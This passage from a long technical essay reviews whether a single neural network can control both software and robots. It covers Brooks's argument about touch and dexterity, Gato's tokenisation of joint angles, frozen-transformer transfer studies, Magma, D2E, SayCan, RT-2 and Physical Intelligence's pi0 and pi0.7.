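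Some very old skills need little computation, though Moravec's estimate may still be far too low. The robots Tom and Jerry avoided obstacles with 256 logic gates. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a network to make a four-legged robot walk on flat ground. The training ran in simulation on a single graphics card and took less than four minutes.

Minsky favoured the third explanation, that people are least aware of what their minds do best. A programmer follows the rules of algebra consciously and can write them down, but she can't write down how she recognises a cup. This explains why programs written by hand did well at algebra and badly at vision. It also implies that the gap should shrink once machines learn from examples, as it did with images.

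The gap has also closed in common sense, which Moravec did not expect. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, he grouped common sense with perception and movement as areas in which computers were a million times less capable than people. His example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Common sense was hard to program, but language models have since learned enough of it to avoid that mistake, mostly from the large amount of text that people had written.

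That suggests that much of what remains hard is hard because suitable data is lacking. Evolution's contribution is difficult to measure as data. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or less than 800 megabytes at two bits each, so newborns can't inherit a large library of recorded movements. But selection over an enormous number of lives produced those letters, and nobody knows how much of that experience a machine would have to repeat.

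### Brooks on hands and touch

Brooks returned to the subject in September 2025 with an essay titled *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoid robots largely on videos of people using their hands, and Brooks predicted that this would fail. He had a commercial interest in the question, since he had co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was working at a company that builds wheeled warehouse robots.

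Brooks argues that machine learning's successes in speech recognition, image recognition and language models all depended on people first putting the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, usually cut sound into frames of around 25 milliseconds and divide each frame into frequency bands. Engineers could prepare data in these ways because people had spent a century or more recording and transmitting sound, images and text for other people. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, send it somewhere else and play it back.

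He then argues that dexterity depends on touch. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and drops matches and takes about four times as long, although she can still see everything and feel the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 light-touch receptors, including around 1,000 at each fingertip, and a camera filming the hand records none of their signals.

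Brooks also doubts that the companies are training the right kind of policy. Most robot learning maps what the robot senses now to what it does now. He suspects that people follow a plan for a whole manipulation and use touch to adjust it as they go. This is a change from his work in the 1980s, when he connected sensors to motors with no planner in between.

The essay also discusses the danger of robots falling. If a robot is twice as large in every dimension, its mass grows by a factor of $2^3 = 8$, and Brooks calculates that its motors must put in eight times as much energy to keep it balanced. If it falls, the energy is 16 times as large, because the heavier robot also falls from twice the height. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. This danger doesn't affect whether one engine could control such robots.

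### Can a robot learn dexterity from sight?

Readers of the essay raised some good objections. One mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from most people's, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and pick out the right object unseen. Another reader pointed out that sceptics once made the same argument about language, saying that machines couldn't learn it without experience of the things words refer to. Language models then learned it from enough text. The reader still doubted that anyone could afford to collect as much data about hands.

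Work on robots trained from camera images provides more direct evidence. In 2023 Tony Zhao, Chelsea Finn and colleagues taught a pair of cheap robot arms to open a small condiment cup and slot a battery into place, using about ten minutes of demonstrations. The arms had cameras and joint readings but no touch sensors, and they succeeded in most trials. The demonstrators had guided the arms mainly by sight. If an operator can do a task that way, a policy trained on camera images can in principle learn it too.

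That still leaves the tasks for which the operator would need to feel the object. Brooks accepts that robots can learn to fold towels from demonstrations, and he agrees with his colleague Benjie Holson that this works because folding doesn't require fine force or touch. His claim is about everything a human hand can do, so the battery and condiment cup tasks are weak counterexamples. The demonstrations also differ from the videos at Figure and Tesla because they include the exact joint movements that the robot has to make.

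A result from 2026 fits Brooks's diagnosis better than his timetable. Fox News reports that the robotics company Genesis AI has unveiled GENE-26.5, a model that controls a robot hand built to match a human one. People wear a glove that records their movements and the pressure on their hands, and the company combines this data with videos and simulation. Genesis AI co-founder Theo Gervet says the hands can make an omelette in a 20-step process. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, whereas Genesis AI hopes to begin small deployments with partners within the year.

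These are a company's claims about its own videos, and they don't include a success rate. Even if the robot can make the omelette reliably, the pressure data may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. The company could find out by training the same model without the pressure readings and comparing the two on tasks such as lighting a match. If touch made a large difference, Brooks would be right about what the other companies are missing. A single engine could still learn to use touch data, as language models have learned to use images, once somebody had recorded enough of it.

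## Gato and other networks trained on both screens and robots

Recordings of robots are scarce, but people and programs have left an enormous record of what they do on screens. Several groups have therefore each trained one neural network on both, hoping that a network that had learned from games, buttons or text would have less to learn about controlling a robot. The best known is Gato, which DeepMind announced in May 2022. With a single set of weights, it played Atari games, captioned photographs, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm.

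### One sequence for words, buttons and joints

Gato is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It reads a sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, so DeepMind's team had to turn every kind of data into tokens. They encoded pieces of words as whole numbers from 0 to 31,999. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network converted each square into the format the transformer uses internally. Button presses in a game were already whole numbers.

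Joint angles are harder because they vary continuously. The team first compressed each sensor reading $x$ with the formula

$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(100\,|x| + 1)}{\ln(100 \times 256 + 1)}$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ is the sign of $x$. They then divided the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and added 32,000 to the bin number, to keep these tokens separate from the text. For a joint at 0.5 radians:

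1. The compressed value is $\ln 51 / \ln 25{,}601 = 3.932 / 10.150 \approx 0.387$.
2. Its position in the range is $(0.387 + 1)/2 \times 1{,}024 \approx 710$, so it falls in bin 710.
3. The token is $32{,}000 + 710 = 32{,}710$.

A joint at 0.51 radians gets the next token, 32,711. The steps are much finer near zero, where readings of 0 and 0.01 are 34 tokens apart. Movement commands in Gato's tasks already lie between −1 and 1, so they are not compressed, and a command of 0.5 becomes token 32,768.

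For each moment of a task, the sequence contains the observation, a separator and then the action. During training, Gato had to predict only the text and the actions. When it controls a robot, it produces the action tokens one at a time, and ordinary software converts them back into a command.

The same token can represent a shoulder in one task and a wheel in another, and Gato must infer which from the rest of the sequence. The shared format therefore lets one network handle both software and robotics without giving it any information about what they have in common.

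### The 20-hertz limit

Gato was trained on 604 tasks, 596 of which involved controlling something, usually in a game or a simulation. About 85% of the training samples came from these control tasks, and the rest were text and images. Recordings of a real robot arm made up little more than 1% of the samples.

Most of the control data came from hundreds of specialised agents that had each already mastered one task, and Gato learned to imitate them. *A generalist agent new DeepMind publication*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that it was unclear whether Gato could learn new tasks without examples of expert performance.

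Gato had about 1.2 billion weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, which was two years older. DeepMind kept Gato small so that it could control a real robot arm. The arm needed 20 commands a second, or one every 50 milliseconds. If a command takes five tokens, and each token requires a pass through the whole network, each pass can take at most 10 milliseconds. On the same hardware, a network ten times as large would take roughly ten times as long, so the arm would get only about two commands a second.

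The team also trained versions with 79 million and 364 million weights, and the larger versions did better after the same amount of training. So the arm's control rate, by limiting Gato's size, probably made it worse at conversation and games, which didn't require answers within 50 milliseconds. This is a drawback of using one network for everything, although faster chips reduce it and engineers can avoid it by giving the robot a separate fast controller.

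### Games, conversation and blocks

DeepMind scored most control tasks on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the specialist that Gato had imitated.

| Domain | Gato's result |
|---|---|
| Control tasks overall | At least half the specialist's score on more than 450 tasks |
| Atari games | At least the average human score on 23 of 51 games |
| Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated arm | More than half the specialist's score on 44 of 45 tasks |
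| Conversation | Often relevant, but also often superficial or wrong |
| Stacking unfamiliar blocks with a real arm | 50.2% success rate |

Half a specialist's score is a low standard, since a robot that does half as well as a good one may be useless. The block-stacking result is more impressive. The arm had to put a red object on a blue one and ignore a green one, and the objects had awkward shapes that it had not practised with. An earlier DeepMind network trained only to stack blocks had succeeded 49% of the time. When the test objects were also in the training data, Gato succeeded in 75.6% of trials and the specialist in 74.6%, so learning hundreds of other tasks had done no visible harm to Gato's stacking.

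Training on many tasks together may have done more harm to Gato's Atari play. DeepMind trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it reached human level on 44 games, almost twice as many as Gato. This looks like the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues warn about. But Atari made up a minority of Gato's training samples, so the Atari-only network also got far more training on those games.

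### Storing many skills and sharing them

Gato's scores show that one set of weights can do many tasks, but not that training on one task improved performance on another. To show transfer, researchers have to compare how well two copies of a network do one task when the copies differ only in whether they were also trained on another.

DeepMind removed four tasks from Gato's training data: balancing a pole on a cart, assembling parts with a simulated arm, collecting apples in a maze, and playing the Atari game Boxing. Gato could read only 1,024 tokens at once, too few to fit a useful demonstration, so the team taught it each task by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. They compared four starting points for fine-tuning: networks previously trained on all the other data, on the same domain only, or on text and images only, and networks with no previous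 training.

Earlier training helped on the first three tasks but not on Boxing. DeepMind suggested that the game looks too different from everything else. Training on text and images alone brought little or no advantage on the cart and assembly tasks, which used no pictures. These results are the closest Gato's experiments came to testing whether non-physical knowledge helps a model control a body, and they were discouraging.

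The largest gain came on the real arm. Researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of a new task, putting the blue object on the green one. After fine-tuning on them, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained only on these demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. However, Gato had already been trained to stack red on blue with the same arm. The experiment therefore shows that training on one stacking task helps with another, but provides very little evidence about whether training on Atari or conversation helps.

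*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) similarly judged that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework", and reported the team's hope that larger models would generalise much better.

### A language model with frozen weights

A year before Gato, a group at Berkeley, Facebook and Google tested more directly whether a network learns something general from language. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) took GPT-2, which had learned only from text, and froze almost all of its weights. They trained new input and output layers and made some small adjustments inside the network, which together came to 0.086% of the weights in the version for classifying small photographs. Any computation that combined different parts of an image had to use connections that GPT-2 had learned from text.

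The frozen model did about as well as transformers trained entirely on the new task, across seven tasks that included arithmetic on nested lists, recognising handwritten digits and predicting how proteins fold. The comparison was somewhat uneven. Some of the fully trained transformers had only 3 layers, because large ones were hard to train on such small datasets, while the frozen model's best photograph score came from a 36-layer version.

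The comparison with other frozen networks of about the same size is more useful, because it separates what GPT-2 had learned from what any transformer can do:

| What the frozen network had learned from | Digits | Photographs | List arithmetic | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 98.0% | 68.2% | 38.4% | 12.7% |
| Nothing (random weights) | 91.7% | 61.7% | 34.3% | 9.3% |
| Photographs | 97.8% | 72.5% | 37.4% | 7.5% |

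Pretraining on text helped on all four tasks, but random weights came surprisingly close. Pretraining on photographs instead gave better results on photographs but worse results on proteins. Lu and colleagues suggested that proteins resemble language because both consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar. They also tried random weights with the same average and spread as GPT-2's in each layer. This recovered most of the gain on digits and lists but made the photograph score worse, so part of the benefit of text may have come from starting the weights at a better scale.

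Later in 2021, Danielle Rothermel, Jakob Foerster and colleagues repeated the experiments with more carefully tuned learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the weights. They found that the frozen models had done well relative to fully trained ones only because the original learning rates were poorly chosen. Language training still helped, or at least did no harm, but only if all the weights could then change.

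None of Lu's tasks involved an action. In 2022 Machel Reid, Yutaro Yamada and Shixiang Gu studied tasks that did in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They further trained language models on recordings of Atari games and simulated walking bodies. This was three to six times faster than training from scratch, and the final scores were often better.

Che Wang, Keith Ross and colleagues tested the apparent transfer from reading to walking by replacing the Wikipedia text with meaningless data. Sequences of random symbols gave about the same benefit as Wikipedia, and sequences in which each symbol depended only on the one before gave more. The benefit from Wikipedia can't have been knowledge about the world, since random symbols contain none. Any claim that software experience helps a robot should therefore show that it helps more than an equal amount of practice on something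 irrelevant.

### Magma and the conflict between buttons and grippers

Microsoft's *Magma* brought software and robotics closer together. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained the 8.6-billion-weight model on about 2.7 million screenshots of websites and phone apps, 970,000 recorded robot movements, 25 million samples from videos, and ordinary pictures with text. On a screen, Magma outputs actions such as a click and its coordinates. For a robot, it outputs changes in the position and angle of the end effector, using 256 tokens that its language model rarely used. RT-2, an earlier language model retrained for robots, also output movements as tokens.

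Simply mixing the two kinds of data made the model worse, even though both were now encoded as tokens. Yang and colleagues then added a training task that both kinds of data could share. They drew numbered marks on the images, such as on buttons in a screenshot or points along a robot arm, and trained the model to pick the relevant mark. For videos and robot recordings, the model also had to predict the path each mark would follow over the next frames. A tracking program produced these paths automatically, so videos of people cooking could serve as training data even without recorded joint angles for their hands.

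Yang and colleagues measured the effects by testing the models without fine-tuning. The first column of scores is from ScreenSpot, where the model must find the right item on a screen. The other two columns show success rates in simulations of two robots.

| Training data | Finding items on a screen | Bridge robot | Google robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 57.7% | | |
| Robots only | | 22.2% | 35.7% |
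| Screens and robots | 56.2% | 17.5% | 31.5% |
| Screens, robots and videos | 57.4% | 17.7% | 37.5% |
| The same, with marks and paths | 61.4% | 35.4% | 52.3% |

The third row shows fairly clear negative transfer, because adding screen data to the robot data lowered the success rate on both robots. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the different images and actions in the two domains. The effect on screen tasks was more mixed than they suggest in their summary. On a second test, the model trained on both kinds of data improved from 68.5% to 89.1% at locating a described element of a web page, but its accuracy at choosing what to click for a given instruction fell from 58.3% to 21.4%.

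With the marks and paths, one set of weights did better in both domains than either separate model, which is good evidence for sharing weights. The shared model also beat OpenVLA, which was trained on the same collection of robot recordings and scored 14.5% and 31.7% on the two robots.

This result is not yet evidence that training on screens helped the robots. To show that, Yang and colleagues would have needed to train a model on the robot data and videos, with marks and paths, but without screenshots. The paths are the addition most obviously useful to a robot, and screenshots have none because they don't show continuous movement. If the model without screenshots did just as well, all of the robots' improvement would have come from the videos and the new exercise.

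Other groups have built similar agents. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes GEA, a single agent for robot manipulation, navigation, games and controlling apps, which picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated homes 83% of the time. *OmniActor* (2025) places GEA and Magma in a new line of research on agents for both digital and physical worlds. It also reports that mixing digital and physical data hurt performance. It traces the conflict to the later layers of the network, while the early layers benefited from both kinds of data. OmniActor therefore shares the early layers and uses separate weights for each domain in the later ones, an arrangement the paper compares to the cerebrum and cerebellum. The result is one system with two specialised ends, much like the successful generalists that Goldfeder and colleagues expect.

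### From desktop games to a robot arm

*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by the company MAUM.AI, is the cleanest test of whether training on screens transfers to robots. The team first trained a vision-language model with a billion weights to play desktop games, then fine-tuned it on robot tasks. They compared it with the same model fine-tuned on the same tasks without the game training. Unlike Magma's comparison, this one isolates the effect of the game training.

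Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games, including *Minecraft*, *Grand Theft Auto V* and *Stardew Valley*, in one month. DROID, a robot dataset of comparable size, took 50 people a year to collect. The game training used 259 of the 335 hours of play.

To get more data, Choi and colleagues trained a second model to infer the key presses and mouse movements behind gameplay videos on YouTube. This is easier than choosing what to do, because the video shows the result of each action. The model used footage from a tenth of a second ahead, and without it, its estimates of mouse movement were almost useless. It labelled another 1,055 hours of play.

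That second model also handled a small version of the embodiment problem. In an unfamiliar shooting game, its estimates of mouse movement were wrong by a factor of about three, because every game converts mouse movement into camera movement differently. When given a short sample of play with the correct actions, it estimated the scale almost exactly, with no change to its weights. Adjusting to a new robot arm is harder, but it also requires learning how far the arm moves for a given command.

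Choi and colleagues then tested the main model on robots:

| Test | No games | 259 hours of recorded play | With the YouTube videos added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated tabletop tasks | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| The longest LIBERO tasks alone | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Meta-World | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| CANVAS, simulated navigation | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Real arm, cube into a box | 70% | 80% | 80% |

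The long LIBERO tasks account for about ten of the twelve points gained overall. On the shorter tasks, the model trained without games already succeeded more than 90% of the time. Games may therefore have taught the model more about carrying out a sequence of steps than about handling objects. The results from the YouTube videos fit this interpretation. Training on the videos improved navigation, where Choi and colleagues think high-level planning matters most, but lowered the LIBERO score, perhaps because manipulation needs more exact examples than an automatic labeller can supply.

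The tests on the real arm provide much weaker evidence because each model had only 30 attempts. The success rates of 70% and 80% mean 21 and 24 successes, and a difference of three could easily be luck. *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (2026), a later project that also learns from desktop recordings, evaluated its robots only in simulation.

Choi and colleagues argue that games help because they link what a player sees to what the player does, over long stretches and in many different worlds. They may be right, but Che Wang's result with random symbols suggests that any extra training on sequences might have helped. Researchers could test this by training a copy of the model on the same games with the actions shuffled. If the copy did much worse on the long tasks, the link between seeing and acting would be the likely cause of the benefit.

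Even if the benefit is real, it came from games, many of which involve moving through three-dimensional worlds and picking up objects. Choi and colleagues didn't train the model to write programs, and steering a player around a wall is much closer to robotics than fixing a failed test is. They also fine-tuned the model for the robot tasks and didn't test whether it could still play games afterwards. D2E is therefore better evidence than Gato that training on screen tasks can help a model control a robot, but weaker evidence that one set of weights can keep both skills.

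### General Intuition's eight minutes

The start-up General Intuition raised $320 million in June 2026 to build models that act in both virtual and physical environments, according to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026). The company trains the models on billions of gameplay clips instead of collecting hundreds or thousands of hours of robot data.

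In General Intuition's favourite demonstration, an agent plays a game similar to *Fortnite* on a monitor while a large four-legged robot explores the office. i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act* reports that the same model powers both. The company adapted the model to the robot with eight minutes of real data, collected on a street rather than in the office. Silicon Canals adds that the robot used only a front camera while people walked through and objects appeared in its way. It occasionally bumps into a chair leg or a bin.

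All of this comes from the company's own demonstration, which included no success rate and no comparison model. If the account is accurate, eight minutes is remarkably little, and the change from street to office suggests that the robot had not just memorised a route. But exploring is an easy task. Brooks's robot Allen did it for hours without any learning, although Allen had a ring of sonars and this robot has one camera.

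It also matters whether the model controlled the legs directly. Commercial four-legged robots usually come with a controller that keeps them balanced and turns a command such as "forward and slightly left" into steps. If General Intuition's robot had one, the model only had to steer from a camera image, which is almost exactly what a player does in a first-person game. Eight minutes would then be enough to learn how this robot responds to steering, and the controller, rather than the engine, would have handled the hardest part of moving the body.

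The company could easily settle much of this by fine-tuning an ordinary vision model on the same eight minutes and comparing the two models' collisions per hour. If the game-trained model collided far less often, that would show the games had taught it something about moving through the physical world, though steering a robot around an office takes much less skill than putting a cup in a dishwasher.

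## Language models retrained as robot controllers, from RT-2 to π0.7

Games can teach a network to steer, but they contain little of the everyday knowledge a household robot needs, such as the fact that a sponge soaks up a spill. Language models have plenty of this knowledge. In 2022 researchers at Google used a language model to choose among skills a robot already had, and a year later they retrained such models to output the robot's movements directly. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind have since built robot controllers from retrained language models. Most of these controllers have more than one part.

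### SayCan picks a skill

A language model contains a lot of information about chores but none about the particular robot it is instructing. If someone reports a spilled drink, it may suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot doesn't have one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by making the model choose from a fixed list of skills. The system, SayCan, ran on a one-armed wheeled robot with 551 skills, such as "pick up the sponge" and "go to the table". Separately trained networks carried out the skills.

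At each step, SayCan gives every skill a score:

$$\text{score}(\ell) = p(\ell \mid i) \times p(c \mid s, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the description of the skill, $i$ is the person's instruction, $s$ is the current situation, and $c$ means that the skill succeeds. The language model supplies the first probability, which is how likely the skill is to be a sensible next step. Another network supplies the second, having learned by trial and error when each skill works. With some invented probabilities for the spilled drink:

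| Skill | Sensible next step | Would work now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

No sponge is in view, so picking one up would probably fail and the robot looks for one first. SayCan then adds that step to the text and scores all the skills again, repeating this until "done" scores highest.

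Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 kitchen tasks and found that using the second probability nearly doubled performance. With PaLM, a large Google language model, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the tasks in a mock kitchen, and the robot completed 74%. With FLAN, an earlier language model, it chose correctly for 70% and the robot completed 61%. The better language model therefore helped the robot complete more tasks without any change to its skills, as one would hope from a shared engine.

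But the language model did not affect how the hand closed around a sponge. Like Shakey's planner, it could only arrange routines that engineers had prepared for its robot. SayCan also does not satisfy the strongest of the four claims, because its skills were trained networks rather than fixed controllers.

### RT-2 writes movements as text

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, objected that the low-level controllers in systems of this kind do not benefit from the language model's knowledge. They started with two vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, which take in pictures and text and produce text, and retrained the models themselves to produce movements. They called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

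Each RT-2 action is a row of eight numbers. One ends the task, three change the position of the end effector, three change its angle, and one sets the gripper. Like Gato, RT-2 divides each movement's range into equal steps, 256 in its case, and writes the number of the step, such as 166.

Gato had separate tokens for movement, but the PaLI-X version of RT-2 reuses the tokens for ordinary numbers, so a movement value of 166 is represented by the token that already stood for 166 in text. The model receives the robot's task as a question about a picture and outputs a row of numbers as the answer. Retraining added no new weights, so RT-2 is about as pure an example as anyone has built of language and robot control sharing the same weights.

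The robot data came from RT-1, an earlier Google project in which 13 robots recorded about 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months in an office kitchen. Brohan and colleagues mixed the demonstrations with pictures and text from the models' original training so that the models would keep what they had learned from the web while learning to control a robot.

In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. The gap was larger for instructions that required knowledge missing from the robot data, such as putting an object on a particular number or icon, where RT-2 averaged 60% and RT-1 17%. With an extra step of written reasoning, RT-2 could also identify a rock as a usable hammer.

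Brohan and colleagues also varied the training, and measured success in unfamiliar conditions:

| Weights | Starting point | Further training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Random weights | Robot data | 9% |
| 5 billion | Vision-language model | Robot and web data | 44% |
| 55 billion | Vision-language model | Robot data | 52% |
| 55 billion | Vision-language model | Robot and web data | 63% |

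The top two rows come close to the test proposed earlier, which replaces the large network with an untrained one and measures how much performance drops. The drop from 44% to 9% probably exaggerates the benefit of web training, because five billion random weights are far too many to train on 130,000 demonstrations. RT-1 had reached 32% on much the same robot data with only 35 million weights. Even the gain over RT-1 is large enough to show that knowledge from the web transferred to a robot.

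The knowledge that transferred was mostly about what things are and what people mean. Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that RT-2's physical skills were limited to those in the robot data. It could move a can to an unfamiliar place, but it couldn't learn a new way of gripping from a web page. The results are evidence that training on pictures and text helps a robot, but Brohan and colleagues didn't test whether RT-2 could write programs.

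### Why later systems divided the model

The largest RT-2 model was too big to run on a computer on the robot, so it ran on a cluster of Google's own chips and sent the robot one to three commands a second over a network. The version with 5 billion weights produced about five commands a second. These rates are adequate for picking up a can but too slow to react if it starts to slip.

Writing each number as a token adds to the problem, as it did for Gato. Two arms, each with seven joints and a gripper, need 16 numbers per command, or 800 tokens a second at 50 hertz.

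Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, offered a solution in October 2024 with π0. π0 pairs a vision-language model of 3 billion weights with an action network of 300 million. The larger model processes the images and the instruction. The action network uses the larger model's internal signals to produce a *chunk* of 50 future commands at once.

It learned to do this by flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into movements. During training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk $A$ and a chunk of random numbers $\varepsilon$ and mixes them:

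$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1 - \tau)\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). The network receives the mixture and learns to predict $A - \varepsilon$, the direction from the noise to the movement. To control the robot, it starts from fresh noise and takes a few steps in the direction it predicts. Suppose the right command for one joint is 0.6 and the random start is −0.4. The direction is then 1.0, and five steps of 0.2 lead from −0.4 to 0.6.

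Flow matching has an advantage over training a network to output one best guess. If half the demonstrators reached round a vase on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements would hit the vase. Flow matching can produce the left-hand path from one random start and the right-hand path from another.

π0.7, the company's model of April 2026, uses the same arrangement. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a vision-language model of 4 billion weights with an action network of 860 million. The action network takes five steps to produce 50 commands, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new chunk. At 50 hertz that takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, so the model makes a fresh set of commands only two or three times a second, hardly more often than the largest RT-2. The arm moves smoothly because each set contains enough commands to fill the gap.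 The drawback is that a cup that slips just after a chunk begins may go uncorrected for half a second.

Helix, which the humanoid company Figure introduced in February 2025, has two parts that run at different speeds. Humanoid.Guide's *Helix* calls it a "dual-system architecture", and Figure named the parts after psychologists' distinction between quick intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). System 2 is a vision-language model with 7 billion weights that updates its summary of the scene and the task seven to nine times a second. System 1 has 80 million weights and sends 200 commands a second to the robot's upper body. It also receives camera images directly, so it can respond to a slip without waiting for System 2.

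In early 2026 Figure extended the design to the legs. eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that coordinates walking, balancing and handling objects. Helix 02 adds a third layer, System 0, a network of 10 million weights that runs at 1,000 hertz to keep the body balanced. Figure trained all three layers, whereas the roboticists who arrived at three layers around 1990 wrote theirs by hand. Figure has filmed the robot working at a dishwasher for four minutes, a task similar to the cup task. Figure published no success rates, according to Utomo's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026), a post on the blog of the customer-service software company eesel.

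### Is a divided model still one engine?

A sceptic could describe Helix as two connected engines. Its small network has learned where the fingers should go, which rules out the strongest claim for Helix, and the same is true of π0. Both systems could still support the case for shared weights if their large networks do a substantial share of the work.

The parts of π0.7 depend on each other more than the sceptic's description suggests. The vision-language model also trains on robot data, predicting movements as tokens much as RT-2 did, so it learns about bodies itself. It influences the action network, but Ai and colleagues block the action network's errors from changing the larger model's weights. They report that this keeps the larger model's training comparatively stable. OmniActor separates the later layers of its network for a similar reason, after screen and robot data had interfered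 with each other.

Physical Intelligence compared π0 with a smaller version that had no pretrained vision-language model, and the smaller version did worse. But it had 470 million weights, compared with π0's 3.3 billion, so pretraining, size or both could explain the difference. RT-2's comparisons are better evidence about the effect of pretraining.

Even if each of these systems has a single engine, that engine may not also be able to write software. Ai and colleagues built π0.7 on Gemma 3, a small Google model that can write simple programs. They kept some plain text in the training data, but they tested π0.7 only on robot tasks. Giving Gemma 3 and π0.7 the same programming exercises would show how much of Gemma 3's programming ability remained after the robot training, and it would cost very little compared with running the robots.

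### Learning from other bodies

Robot data is still scarce even when the model is divided. Laboratories can pool their recordings, but the commands recorded from one arm may be wrong for another. In October 2023 a group of 21 institutions nevertheless pooled theirs in the Open X-Embodiment dataset, which has more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. They didn't align the robots' coordinate systems, so the same command could produce quite different movements on two robots.

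The researchers retrained RT-2 on a selection of this data and tested whether it could make Google's robot perform skills that appeared only in Bridge, a dataset recorded on a smaller arm. The original RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time and the retrained version 75.8%. When the researchers left out Bridge, the rate fell to 42.8%, which means that much of the improvement came from the smaller arm's recordings. Pooling lowered RT-1's success rate from 92% to 73% on tasks for which Google already had plenty of data, probably because the model, with 35 million weights, was too small to absorb the rest.

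Google DeepMind reported a similar transfer to a humanoid in September 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Gemini Robotics 1.5 learned some tasks only on ALOHA 2, a robot with two light arms, and could do them just as well on a pair of Franka arms and on Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik.

These results are good evidence that many robot bodies can share one engine. They are weaker evidence that the engine could also handle software, because picking up a spoon with one robot arm is much more like picking it up with another than like using a debugger.

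### How π0.7 learned to fold shirts on a new arm

Robot learning usually works best with carefully selected demonstrations. If the data mixes good and bad attempts, an ordinary training method blends them into mediocre behaviour. Ai and colleagues used the bad attempts anyway and labelled them. Each training example for π0.7 comes with a description that can include:

- the whole task and the current step, such as "peel vegetables" and "pick up the peeler"
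- pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later
- the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake
- whether the commands refer to the joints or to the end effector

When the robot works on its own, the system instructs the model to make a fast attempt of quality 5 without mistakes. Labeling the training data for speed, quality and mistakes let the team train on failures, videos of people, and recordings of earlier models at work. On laundry, π0.7 kept improving as the team added lower-quality data with these labels, but adding such data without them could make it worse.

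Some of π0.7's training recordings came from specialist versions of an earlier model, each of which had learned a single job by trial and error. π0.7 matched these specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour. Goldfeder and colleagues predicted that a specialist should win at its own job when resources are limited. π0.7 is a counterexample, but a qualified one, because it had learned from the specialists. Its performance fell when Ai and colleagues removed all recordings of earlier models from training.

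The most striking test used a pair of UR5e arms, industrial arms much longer and heavier than the ones in most of the training data. π0.7's training data included these arms doing other tasks, but not folding laundry. Its folding data came mostly from small, light arms mounted at one edge of a table. People operating those arms tend to tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it. With the UR5e arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which better suits the position of those arms.

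For comparison, ten experienced operators folded shirts with the UR5e arms by remote control. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never tried this task on the UR5e.

| | Average progress through the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |

The operators' 80.6% came from their first attempts with arms that the team found awkward to control, and they would presumably have improved with practice. π0.7's result is still impressive, because folding a shirt takes a series of precise grasps, and the movements that worked on the UR5e differed from those in the folding data.

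π0.7 also had help. Its folding improved considerably when a separate image generator drew pictures of how the cloth and grippers should look a few seconds later. That generator has 14 billion weights, nearly three times as many as π0.7 itself, and it had learned from pictures and videos on the web. Anyone who counts engines should count it too.

### Was the air fryer new?

Ai and colleagues also asked π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no robot data. They write that the instruction alone would not have worked because the task has too many stages. A person therefore coached the robot with commands such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", and π0.7 did much better with this help than the company's earlier models. The team then trained a planning model on the coach's instructions, and it directed the robot about as well as the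 coach had.

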